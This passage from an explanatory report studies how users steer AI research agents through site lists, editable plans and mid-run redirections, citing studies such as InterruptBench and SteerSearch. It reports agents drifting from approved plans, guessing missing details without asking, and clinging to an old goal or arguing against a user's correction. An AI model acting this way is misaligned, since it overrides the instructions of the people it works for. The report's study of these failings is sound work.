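For the closed corpus, the same share can't exceed 48.5%, because it addressed no more questions than that. Even if a user throws away every web answer with a single flagged source, the web still comes out ahead, by 61% to at most 48.5%. (The calculation mixes shares of answers with shares of evaluations, so it is only approximate.)

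The result could change if answers with flagged sources do harm. About 90% of such answers from the web addressed the question, so they account for 65/187 × 0.90, or 0.31, of all questions. If an answer with no flagged source is worth 1, a failure to answer 0, and an answer with a flagged source −h, then the web is worth 0.61 − 0.31h per question and the corpus at most 0.485. These values are equal when h is about 0.4, so the corpus can be the better choice if an answer with a flagged source does more than roughly 40% as much harm as an answer without one does good.

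That threshold is low enough to matter for medical or legal questions. For most of the questions in the study, it probably understates how reliable the web answers were, because one flagged source out of five or six doesn't make an answer wrong. The students judged 47% of the web answers with flagged sources to be publishable with minor edits.

The type of question also matters. For comparisons with other countries, such as Norway's relationship with the EU, the students flagged a source in 58% of web answers, so at most 42% were free of flags. The corpus addressed at least 45% of these questions. There were few such answers, but the corpus may have done better here even without counting any harm from flagged answers.

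### A filter on the live web

The Icelandic corpus was an unusually severe restriction because nobody had updated it since 2013 and many of the questions were about the debate in 2026. A maintained collection would have covered more of those questions. The study is also limited because a language model wrote the questions, the students could see which answers came from the web, and the service gives direct answers to single questions, whereas a research agent plans and writes a long report.

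The researchers never tested a hard filter on the open web, which is the biggest gap for a ChatGPT user with a site list. Such a filter would find current pages on the permitted sites, so it should usually have better coverage than a frozen archive. How close it would come to the 91.5% for the whole web is unknown and must depend heavily on the list.

Zhang and colleagues did test a hard filter, although a much looser one. They ran 176 questions through Co-STORM, an open-source research agent, with and without a block on eight sites and platforms with user-written content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. With the block, the average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The agent made no extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so its reports rested on fewer sources. The reports' average grade, given by a model that assessed qualities such as coverage and depth,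 fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

The researchers describe this as a loss of quality, but a drop of 0.04 is tiny. They also point out that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, which makes them a poor measure of what the reports lost. They didn't check whether the reports became more accurate. The test suggests that a user can block a few sites without ruining the report, but it doesn't show that a user can safely limit the agent to two or three sites.

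A short list of sources can suit some subjects because one publisher covers nearly all of the material. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* tested 2024 models on questions about preventing infections in hospitals. GPT-4 answered 98.9% of the questions accurately without a restriction and 97.9% when limited to statements from the CDC, the US public health agency. The restriction lowered accuracy only slightly, but it had little room to improve it because GPT-4 already made so few errors.

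Even without a restriction, an agent can miss much of the relevant evidence. The small agent in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* cited only about 40% of it when it did its own searching. If the best heat pump trial is on a university site outside the allowed list, the restriction guarantees that the agent will miss it, though it might have missed it anyway.

### One-sided lists and the default selection

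A site list can also build in the user's bias. Someone who is sure that heat pumps save money might allow only a manufacturers' association and two campaign groups. The agent could then quote every source correctly and still write a one-sided report. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, where every source in an answer can pass even though the answer presents only one side. They also warn that when a public body enforces an approved list, whoever maintains it gains editorial power over what citizens are told.

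The usual reply is that the agent's default selection of sources is a choice too. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to several systems. When GPT-4o-mini searched the web, it cited a median of three sources per answer. It cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries and took only 0.1% of its citations from social media, compared with 13.4% for Google's ordinary results. About 40 of its 100 most-cited domains were also in Google's top 100, which the paper reports as a 25% overlap because it divides the shared domains by all the domains in either list.

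These were short search answers from an old model, but research agents can also rely on few pages. In the study of user-generated content, OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model cited about four pages per question, and Gemini Deep Research cited about 29. A user who restricts the sources of an agent like OpenAI's gives up a small set of pages that someone else's system chose, rather than the whole web.

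The sources selected by default aren't always more concentrated than ordinary search results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines return fewer sources than traditional ones and share only 38% of domains with them, but spread their citations more evenly across sites. An engine can cite few sources for any one question and still vary them a good deal between questions.

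A model's choice of sources depends partly on factors unrelated to their quality. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited 21 major publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, because their sites block the crawler Google uses for Gemini. It also cited government and educational institutions less often than Google Search did. A user reading an answer would have no reason to suspect this. Seo and colleagues found that the company providing the model accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability, and that models from the same company differed little. Switching to a larger model from the same company is therefore unlikely to fix a poor selection.

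Small technical changes can affect a model's citations more than the user's instructions do. In the Icelandic service's own web answers, the model never cited RÚV, and the news outlets it did cite had audiences to the right of the general population. The prompt test used the same questions and a nearly identical prompt, but required the model to return its citations in a fixed format. In that test, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the source instructions and 50 times without them, and the political lean disappeared. The two sets of runs were a few days apart, so the format may not have been the only cause.

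This shows that the default selection of sources isn't neutral, but not that a user's own list would be fairer. A default selection leans the same way for a heat pump enthusiast and a sceptic, so it will sometimes contradict one of them. A personal list tends to favour what its author already believes, and the author is the person least likely to notice. But users know what is on their own list and can change it, which they can't do with a company's search system.

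Users can guard against their own bias by including at least one credible source that they expect to disagree with. They can also run the question again without the list. If the restricted heat pump report says that pumps lower bills and the unrestricted one says they don't, the user should find the figures that differ and read their sources. The disagreement may come from a manufacturer's blog that the user was right to exclude, or from a university trial that should have been on the list.

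## Reviewing and editing a research plan

A source restriction leaves the agent's questions as they are. To change the questions, a user has to change the research plan. For the heat pump question, the plan might be:

1. Find what British households pay for a unit of electricity and a unit of gas.
2. Find how well heat pumps perform in British homes over a year.
3. Find how efficient the gas boilers they replace are.
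4. Find what installation costs and what grants are available.

Reading the plan shows the user how the agent has understood the request, though it doesn't change the run. The forum user whose agent spent ten minutes on the wrong person would probably have caught the mistake by reading a plan first. Approving the plan starts the run, even if the user hasn't read it.

A user can edit the plan by changing the wording of the steps directly, or by sending a message such as "leave out the grants" and having the model rewrite the plan. Sending a message is less work when a change affects several steps. But the model may misunderstand the message or alter steps the user was happy with, so the user has to read the new version.

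### Planning in Gemini and ChatGPT

Gemini's app shows the plan on a card with two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research". In *How Deep Research Works*, Sridhar and Selvan (2025) give two reasons their team at Google had for the card. It lets users steer the research, as a good analyst does by explaining an approach before starting work. It also lets them know that they are about to wait several minutes, which isn't worthwhile for a simple question such as what the weather is.

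Developers who use the same agent through Google's API go through three stages:

1. **Request a plan.** The developer sends the question with a setting called `collaborative_planning` switched on. The agent returns a plan instead of a report.
2. **Refine it.** The developer sends a message asking for changes, along with the ID of the previous exchange, and leaves the setting on. In Google's example, the message asks for more on how Google's TPU chips differ from competitors' hardware and less on their history. The agent returns a new plan, and the developer can repeat this stage as often as necessary.
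3. **Run it.** The developer sends a last message with the setting off, and the agent does the research and writes the report.

Turning the setting off approves the plan, whatever the message says. *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* (2026) warns that a developer who sends "go ahead" with the setting still on won't get a report. Forgetting the setting while asking for a change could be more expensive, because Google treats a missing setting as off and would apparently start the run. In this procedure, developers can change the plan only by sending a message. A developer who wants exact wording can paste in a complete list, but the model still writes the version that the agent will use.

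ChatGPT's agent may ask clarifying questions before it proposes a plan. Missing an error in the plan matters less in ChatGPT than in Gemini's app, because ChatGPT users can still interrupt the run. Neither OpenAI nor Google explains how strictly its agent follows the plan.

### How far a plan binds the agent

If a plan is only text in the model's working context, the model can depart from it at any step. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied this in 21,120 runs of programming agents, using four models and eight variations of the plan. The agents fixed more software problems with the standard plan than without a plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and raised the success rate further, which suggests that the agents had been drifting away from it.

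On programming tasks, agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, because without one they fell back on workflows they had learned in training. A user who edits a research plan badly could likewise make the report worse. Programming differs from research, though, because tests can show whether a fix works.

Some research agents also rewrite the plan during a run. In *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026), a planning agent writes the plan and a search agent uses it to decide what to look up. The planning agent then rereads the plan alongside everything found so far and may change it. If a user could edit the initial plan, the planning agent could later overwrite that edit.

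Other systems store the plan as data that the software acts on. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an assistant that research groups run on their own computers to search their own collections of papers. Each sub-question in its plan has an ID, a status (open, resolved or unresolvable), notes and references to evidence. The agent takes an open sub-question, searches, reads the promising papers and files its notes under that ID. When the agent writes the report, the software retrieves each section's notes by ID, so the agent can't add a section without a matching sub-question. The run normally ends when no sub-questions are open, and Munin can show the user which ones it failed to resolve.

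Fischer and colleagues adopted this design after an earlier version without an explicit plan made long, repetitive sequences of tool calls. *PANINI-DR* (2026) also reports better answers on a set of 150 questions when the agent attached its findings to the sub-questions of a plan instead of keeping notes in prose. The agent gained planning, structured findings and plan revision together, so the test can't show how much the plan itself contributed.

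Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files, holds the agent to its plan more strictly. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that the software keeps track of the current step number. In each round, the model judges whether the plan needs changing and whether the current step is complete. If the plan needs changing, the system returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version. Otherwise, it moves to the next step once the model judges the current one complete, and it gives a final answer after the last step. The agent therefore takes the steps in order, but it can still move on too early if the model wrongly judges a step complete.

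Users can check whether an agent followed the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives a scoring guide they could adapt. The evaluator splits the plan into units and looks for actions or results that show the agent completed each one. Mentioning a unit in its reasoning isn't enough to show that the agent completed it. Extra searches don't count against the agent unless they replace or prevent a planned step. ChatGPT's finished reports include an activity history, so a user who added a step on tariffs can check it for a search about tariffs.

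### Deleting one step and adding another

Suppose the heat pump user makes the same edits as before, deleting step 4 and adding a step on the special electricity tariffs that suppliers offer to households with heat pumps. In a system like Munin, the changes would work through the run like this:

| Step | Change | Effect on searches | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Energy prices | Kept | Still looks up standard unit prices | Section stays |
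| 2. Heat pump performance | Kept | Still looks for field trials | Section stays |
| 3. Boiler efficiency | Kept | Still looks for boiler tests | Section stays |
| 4. Installation and grants | Deleted | No planned searches for installers' prices or grant rules | Section disappears |
| 5. Heat pump tariffs | Added | Looks for tariff rates and when they apply | New section, and possibly a new conclusion |

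The conclusion could change because the tariff affects E, the price of electricity. The threshold of 3.6 for the seasonal performance factor S was calculated for a 90% efficient boiler and electricity at four times the gas price. If households on a heat pump tariff pay an average of only three times the gas price, the threshold falls to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. On a standard tariff, a pump with an S of 3.0 would cost more to run than the boiler, but on the heat pump tariff it would cost less.

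Adding a step doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the new price in the comparison. If it drafts each section only from that section's notes, it could describe the cheaper tariff in one section and still give 3.6 as the threshold in another. The user could reduce this risk by wording the new step as "compare running costs on standard and heat pump tariffs".

Deleting step 4 may also remove more than the user intended. Pages about installation often cover radiators, and larger radiators let a heat pump run at a lower water temperature, which raises S. An agent that doesn't research installation might miss this effect.

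The deleted topic can also come back, because Munin's agent may add sub-questions during the run. If a paper mentions grants, the agent could research them after all. Deleting the line only removes the instruction to look for grants, so a user who wants them left out of the report can also say so in the request.

### Faults that appear only with the evidence

Some problems aren't visible in a plan, even to a careful reader, because they depend on what the agent finds. In one of Sridhar and Selvan's examples, a user asks how to get an athletic scholarship for shot put. The agent finds the qualifying standards for Division I of American college sport and then has to notice that it still needs those for Divisions II and III. In another, it searches for the best roller coaster for children and finds a top-ten list with no information on whether any of the rides suit children.

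The heat pump plan could have a more serious fault of this kind. Step 2 rightly covers performance in British homes, but suppose the best trial's average S of 3.7 leaves out the electricity used by the backup heater on very cold days. With the heater included, S is 3.4. The threshold on a standard tariff is 3.6, so the pump is cheaper than the boiler by the first figure and more expensive by the second. The user couldn't have corrected this at the planning stage unless they already knew how trials measure performance.

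Magentic-UI's agent can search the web while it writes the plan, which might reveal some gaps earlier. But a quick search is unlikely to find a definition buried in a trial report, so the agent also needs to be able to change the plan after reading the evidence. If it must rigidly follow the plan the user approved, it may compare the wrong figures, but if it can replan freely, it may drop a step the user added.

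Magentic-UI avoids this by asking for approval again, but that interrupts the user. When Microsoft tested the system with 12 people, three thought it was excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting changes to it.

### Cocoa

Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) puts the plan inside the document where a researcher already keeps project notes. The team designed it after interviewing nine PhD students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One worried about not feeling enough ownership of the work if an AI made the important decisions.

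In Cocoa, the researcher highlights a question in a document, and the agent proposes several plans based on that question and the surrounding notes. The researcher picks one and can edit its steps like any other bulleted list. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. For example, researchers might have the agent search broadly for papers but pick out the most important ones themselves. If later steps no longer make sense after an edit, Cocoa replaces them. For instance, it would replace a step that expects a list of papers if the step before it now produces a list of authors.

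The researcher can run the whole plan or go one step at a time. The agent pauses when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can open a step's results, remove irrelevant papers and add missing ones before the next step uses those results.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 PhD students and postdocs in computer science and related fields. Each participant worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat window connected to the same agent, which used GPT-4o and a database of research papers. They then rated both systems on five-point scales:

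| Median rating | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 4.5 |
| General usefulness | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the difference in steering was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and no participant rated Cocoa below chat for steering. Cocoa gave researchers a stronger sense of control, but they didn't find its output more useful overall. The study didn't compare the accuracy of the two systems' output.

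The comparison between Cocoa and chat also can't show that editing the plan produced the better rating, because the chat version lacked step-by-step running and editable results as well as an editable plan. How participants spent their time suggests that editing results mattered. They spent 15.2% of the session refining results in Cocoa and 3.1% in chat, but similar shares on planning (21.5% and 17.4%).

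The agent's plans needed only moderate editing. Participants completed 86 steps, of which they edited 28 (33%) and reassigned 15. They also added 12 steps and deleted 4. The unedited steps were not necessarily good, since participants may not have examined all of them.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. In the lab, most participants had given every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do and partly because time was short. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely, developing arguments and working out what was new about an idea. One participant said the search steps gave them "more faith that I was getting a good coverage of the field". Feng and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so it's unclear whether that confidence was justified.

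Participants in both studies often changed a plan after seeing its first results. One participant kept the papers from an earlier search and changed only the next step, to get a different result from them. A few preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming, because they couldn't tell what they would want next. An editable plan seems to suit literature reviews better than brainstorming, since researchers can predict most of a review's steps.

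### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI's plans are short lists of steps in ordinary language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. Users must accept a plan before the system runs it. They can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the system write a new plan. If they edit by hand, the system generates an updated version for them to review.

Mozannar and colleagues expected that reviewing and editing the plan could, among other things, expose ambiguous requests and let users supply knowledge the agent lacks. In their example, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can correct the plan.

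The researchers measured the benefit on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a second language model simulated the user. Without a simulated user, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and 51.9% with one that also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each task.

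These gains didn't come from plan editing alone. Besides commenting on the plan, the simulated users helped when the agent got stuck and supplied a final answer if it didn't give one. The user with the human-written plans, which often contained the correct answer, supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Although instructed to guide the agent indirectly, this user also gave the answer away in about 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself. If all the final answers the user supplied were correct, and the agent would have failed those tasks alone, they account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but not how much of that value comes from reviewing the plan.

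The 12 people in Microsoft's own study oversaw three everyday tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They often edited the plan before the run, usually to add personal preferences. Four said the system followed plans faithfully, while three complained that it didn't incorporate their changes.

Five participants also found the plans wordy or disliked having several ideas packed into one step. Wordy or crowded steps make a plan harder to review, and deleting a step that combines several ideas may remove something useful. One participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't yet clearly understand how the system worked. New users may approve a plan because they don't know what to look for.

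### What first requests leave out

Plan review matters partly because users don't always describe everything they want the first time. To study what users leave out, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They found 203 cases in which a researcher had reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176 of these (87%), the final question contained information missing from the first.

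In 45% of those 176 cases, the first question lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population. It lacked a precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare, in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these. The sample includes only questions that researchers chose to reword, so the 87% doesn't apply to first requests in general.

The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against the original, complete question. Removing the scope or making the technical terms vaguer lowered scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks. Removing preferences lowered scores less, and removing all these kinds of detail at once lowered them the most.

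Citation precision, the share of cited documents that supported their claims, didn't change significantly in the two agents the researchers could test for it. So the vaguer questions made reports less focused without making their citations less reliable. If the heat pump user forgot to write "in Britain", the agent might produce a well-cited report on German homes. The user could notice the problem if the plan mentioned German energy prices, but checking the report's links wouldn't reveal it.

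The agents usually answered without any sign of having noticed such omissions. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking the user. In three of the four kinds of vague question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the problem. The assumptions didn't necessarily cause this difference, since the agents may have noticed mainly the worst ambiguities.

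When a question was vague, the agents also switched between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. More of the words in their queries came from neither the user nor anything they had read, so the models were probably supplying missing details from what they had learned in training.

A plan gives users a chance to catch these guesses before the agent acts on them. It could help most with scope, the detail that researchers omitted most often, because a wrong country or period is easy to recognise. It could also supply a technical term that the user didn't know, such as "seasonal performance factor". But Wen and colleagues didn't test plans. The researchers in their sample added the missing details after reading a full answer, and a four-line plan might not have prompted the same additions. Wen and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT's or Gemini's own research features,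 which may handle vague questions differently.

### What background information changes

Users can also describe their situation at the start and leave the agent to take it into account. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what this changes by giving agents pairs of requests that were identical except for one fact about the user. In a task about backpacking in Southeast Asia, for example, one request ended with "I am male" and the other with "I am female". The agents then worked without further input. The study planned 110 pairs for its main comparison, across 24 tasks and five model families.

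Language models judged which user each search and each final recommendation suited, without knowing which request it came from. Call the two users P and Q. A report scored 1 if its main recommendations suited only P, −1 if they suited only Q, and 0 if they suited both or neither. The difference between the two runs is

d = (s_P − s_Q) / 2

where s_P is the score of the run for P and s_Q is the score of the run for Q. If each report suits only its own user, d is 1. If the two reports lean the same way, d is 0. For searches, the researchers used the average score of all the searches in a run.

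The average difference was 0.15 for searches (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and 0.83 for final recommendations (0.72 to 0.92). The agents mostly investigated the same broad questions for both users. In an earlier exploratory test, runs for both users covered the same sub-problem in 363 of 390 comparisons. In the main comparison, among the 28 pairs whose searches showed no difference and whose reports the judges could classify, 27 had reports that differed in the expected direction.

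The gap between 0.15 and 0.83 partly reflects how the researchers calculated the scores. A report could get the maximum score for a single recommendation that suited its user, as long as none suited the other user. The search score averaged all searches, many of which are neutral. If 15% of the searches in each run suited that run's user and the rest were neutral, d would be 0.15. Liu and colleagues warn that the two scores are not on the same scale, so the gap doesn't show that background information affects recommendations five or six times as strongly as it affects searches.

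The measurements have other weaknesses. The judges could classify only 79% of the pairs for searches and 63% for reports. All the tasks were in Chinese, and the surviving records of the human check cover only 13 items.

Still, the results suggest that telling an agent about yourself at the start can change its advice without changing its research much. This may be fine when different users need the same evidence. For example, an agent could use the same hostel reviews to recommend different hostels to two travellers. It is more worrying when users need different evidence. If the heat pump user mentioned at the start that they live in a flat, the agent might read the same trials in detached houses and base its recommendations for flats on them.

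A user could request that evidence directly with a plan step such as "find trials of heat pumps in flats", then check whether the agent had searched for it. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether such a step works better than a sentence of background. They also didn't let users intervene later, so their results can't show whether steering only at the start is enough.

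## Redirecting a run in progress

A user who approved a good plan may still need to redirect the agent once it is working. ChatGPT allows this during ordinary answers as well as research runs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model can show a plan of its thinking at the start, so the user can redirect it while it is still responding.

When a user redirects a run, the software adds their message to the agent's working context, where the earlier queries, notes and drafts remain. The model chooses its next step based on both the old question and the new one, so it has to determine which material still applies and which work to redo.

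### Additions, revisions and retractions

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, divide interruptions into three kinds. An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out, a revision corrects a mistake in it, and a retraction removes one of its requirements. Users can also change the permitted sources partway through, which affects what the agent may use rather than what they want to know. In the heat pump run, the four might look like this:

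| Kind | Message | Keep | Drop | Do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "I live in a flat" | Energy prices | Trials in detached houses | Look for trials in flats |
| Revision | "The boiler burns oil, not gas" | Electricity price, heat pump trials | Gas price, gas boiler efficiency | Look up oil prices and oil boilers, then recalculate the threshold |
| Retraction | "The trials needn't be British" | Everything found so far | Only the limit itself | Search again without "UK" |
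| Source change | "Don't use manufacturers' sites" | Figures from other sites | Figures from a manufacturer's blog | Find those figures elsewhere |

The revision changes only one word of the request, but it invalidates the threshold of 3.6 for the seasonal performance factor S, because that threshold depended on the price of gas.

A retraction is less dangerous because nothing the agent has found becomes wrong. The risk is that the agent changes nothing, since its British trials still answer the question. It has to widen its search to benefit from the retraction, and agents seldom do that. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analysed more than 14 million real search requests, found that agents mostly narrowed their queries or shifted to a neighbouring topic, and explicitly broadened a query in fewer than 11% of moves.

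### Excluding a source the agent has already read

A hard filter doesn't fully solve the problem when the user excludes a site partway through a run, because text from the manufacturer's blog is already in the working context. The agent may also have copied the blog's performance figure into its notes without the source, or stopped looking for trials because it thought it had the figure it needed.

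Excluding the blog doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. Suppose the blog gave an S of 4.0. This is above the threshold, so the agent's draft concludes that the heat pump is cheaper. If a government trial found an S of 3.7, which is also above the threshold, the conclusion still holds. If the blog was the only source for S, the agent has no basis for a conclusion until it finds another figure.

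*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) also notes, more generally, that withdrawing evidence may leave other support for an answer intact. One of the instructions it tests tells the model to answer from the remaining evidence and keep its earlier answer if that evidence still supports it. A user could include a similar instruction when excluding a site.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether ChatGPT discards what it has already read when a user changes the permitted sources. If a source must not influence the report, starting a new run with the limit in place is safer.

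### InterruptBench

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, InterruptBench, to measure how well agents handle additions, revisions and retractions. They used 165 human-checked tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a shop, a shop's management system, a map and a code-sharing site. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each original request as a first request and a later message. The first request lacked a detail, contained a mistake or had an extra requirement, and the later message corrected this. Together the two meant the same as the original, so the researchers could mark the result with the original task's automatic checks.

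Each agent first worked from the first request alone, and the researchers counted its actions, such as clicks and typed entries. They then replayed the run to 60% of that number, inserted the message and let the agent continue. These success rates, calculated from the paper's counts, compare runs without the message and with it:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
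| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Without the message, agents almost never succeeded on revisions, because they were working on the wrong task. They succeeded much more often on retractions, because following the overly strict request sometimes still produced the right result. The researchers had meant every message to be essential, but some retractions evidently were not.

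Even the best model failed nearly half the tasks after receiving the message. The researchers compared this result with that of an agent that never got the message, so they didn't measure how much harm the interruption did. That would have required a comparison with an agent that had the complete request from the start.

Most agents that adapted successfully did so within about ten actions of the message, after which success rates levelled off. On additions, Opus had completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30, while Sonnet rose from about 40% to 44% over the same span. Ten actions is a large part of these tasks, though, since uninterrupted runs on the same requests averaged between 11 and 15 actions.

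The message affected the length of the agents' output more than the number of actions they took. On additions, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but output rose by 8% for Opus and 44% for Haiku. Nearly all of Haiku's increase came from tasks that it failed both with and without the message. A long pause after a redirection may therefore mean that the agent is struggling rather than being thorough. On revisions and retractions, Opus took fewer actions and wrote less with the message than without it, probably because it no longer had to work with a wrong or overly strict request.

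Agents occasionally failed a task when they received the message, even though they had completed the same task without it. Each agent did this on one to five of the 165 tasks for additions, none to two for revisions, and five to ten for retractions. The counts are small partly because the agents completed so few tasks without the message. On retractions, Mistral Large 3 completed 21 tasks without the message and failed 10 of those with it, while Opus failed 6 of 50. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can also fail on a second attempt when nobody interrupts it. Sonnet's four failed runs on additions took an average of 22 more actions than the successful runs without the message.

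In one of the map tasks, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user interrupted to change the starting point to Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate both routes before answering. When the user corrects the type of boiler, the heat pump agent likewise has to update its threshold and redo any work that depends on it before answering.

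The effect of interrupting later differed between the two models. When the message came 20% of the way through the run, Opus and Sonnet each completed 47% of tasks. When it came 80% of the way through, Opus completed 57% and Sonnet 42%.

These results may not carry over to research reports. InterruptBench tests web navigation with models from late 2025, and its tasks have definite correct results. A web agent can look at a form and see that the old starting point is still there. In a research run, the old goal remains in notes and half-written paragraphs, where it is harder to find.

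### Finding the new answer but giving the old one

After a user redirects a run, an agent can search for and find what the new message asks for, yet still answer the earlier question. Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) call this answer-target anchoring in *STEERSEARCH*. In their example, an agent has worked out that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball team, when the user interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. The agent still needs to remember the team's name, but the answer should now be a number. An anchored agent finds the number and still answers "Harlem Globetrotters". More searching wouldn't help, because the agent already has the evidence.

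The researchers describe an interrupted run as a sequence of goals

u₁, u₂, …, u_K

where u₁ is the first question and each later goal is a message that arrives while the agent is working. The agent keeps all its earlier reasoning, queries and search results, but only its answer to the last goal, u_K, counts. To test this, they took 22,518 questions that require facts from several documents and had GPT-5.4 turn each into a chain of two to five questions. The software sends these one at a time during the run.

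The comparison is with Search-R1, a method that trains models by reinforcement learning to alternate between reasoning and searching. In Search-R1's training the question never changes. SteerSearch uses the same search system and the same number of training examples, 40,000, but makes three changes:

- In 24,000 of the examples, new goals arrive during the run. The other 16,000 are ordinary questions, so the model doesn't come to depend on interruptions.
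- The timing varies at random, with up to five rounds of reasoning and searching before the next goal, so the model can't learn when to expect one.
- If the model answers before the last goal arrives, the software deletes that answer and continues the run. The model can't earn its reward by finishing early, and the old answer isn't there to distract it.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The ordinary questions come from seven standard datasets, and the interrupted ones from four of those.

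| Model | Training | Ordinary questions | Interrupted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 40.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SteerSearch | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Search-R1 | 47.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | SteerSearch | 47.3 | 44.6 |

Both models got much better at handling interruptions without getting worse at ordinary search. The changes of goal during training seem to have helped. Practice with chains of simpler questions doesn't explain the gain, because Search-R1 scored only 17.3 and 34.3 on interrupted runs when the researchers retrained it on the same chains but presented each chain all at once.

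The researchers also tried an extra reward for reasoning that moves towards the new goal. For a piece of reasoning h, they calculated

Δ(h) = sim(h, p) − sim(h, n)

where sim measures similarity of meaning, p is the user's messages including the new one, and n is the messages before it. A positive Δ means the reasoning is closer to the updated request. The reward raised the smaller model's score from 31.3 to 39.6, but Qwen3-4B gained only half a point, and its training took two-thirds longer.

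Another experiment tested which leftovers do the most harm. Leaving the model's old reasoning in place during training lowered scores on interrupted runs by 1.0 and 2.0 points, and leaving its completed answers as well lowered them by 2.8 and 7.5 points. For a research agent, this suggests that a written conclusion is more likely to cause problems than rough notes, and that it is better to redirect the agent before it starts drafting, when possible.

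A language model wrote the test questions, so the researchers also tested the agent on about 200 conversations written by people, sending each follow-up question while the agent was still searching. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, accepting 30% from Qwen3-4B trained with SteerSearch and 6% from the same model trained with Search-R1.

### Larger models

SteerSearch's main models are tiny by commercial standards, but Thakur and colleagues also trained two larger versions of Qwen2.5. On the four datasets used in both tests, interruptions lowered the scores of the Search-R1 versions by about 23 points at 3 billion parameters, 23 at 7 billion and 7 at 14 billion. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, lost only 5. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on a model's training as well as its size.

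Training a model to search can make it worse at handling interruptions. Search-R1 training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary questions from 27.3 to 44.0 but lowered its score on interrupted runs from 21.8 to 15.1. A commercial agent trained only on fixed questions could have the same weakness, even if it searches well.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found a different fault in models working on mathematics and programming problems. They gave each model an altered problem, then corrected the problem partway through the model's reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. The models often doubted the correction and went back to the original wording. In one case, the user explained that scores started at 1 rather than 0, and the model argued from the original problem that they started at 0. The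 researchers saw the same behavior in gpt-oss-120b, and in a rough test of GPT-5.4-Mini for which they had to switch off the model's normal reasoning.

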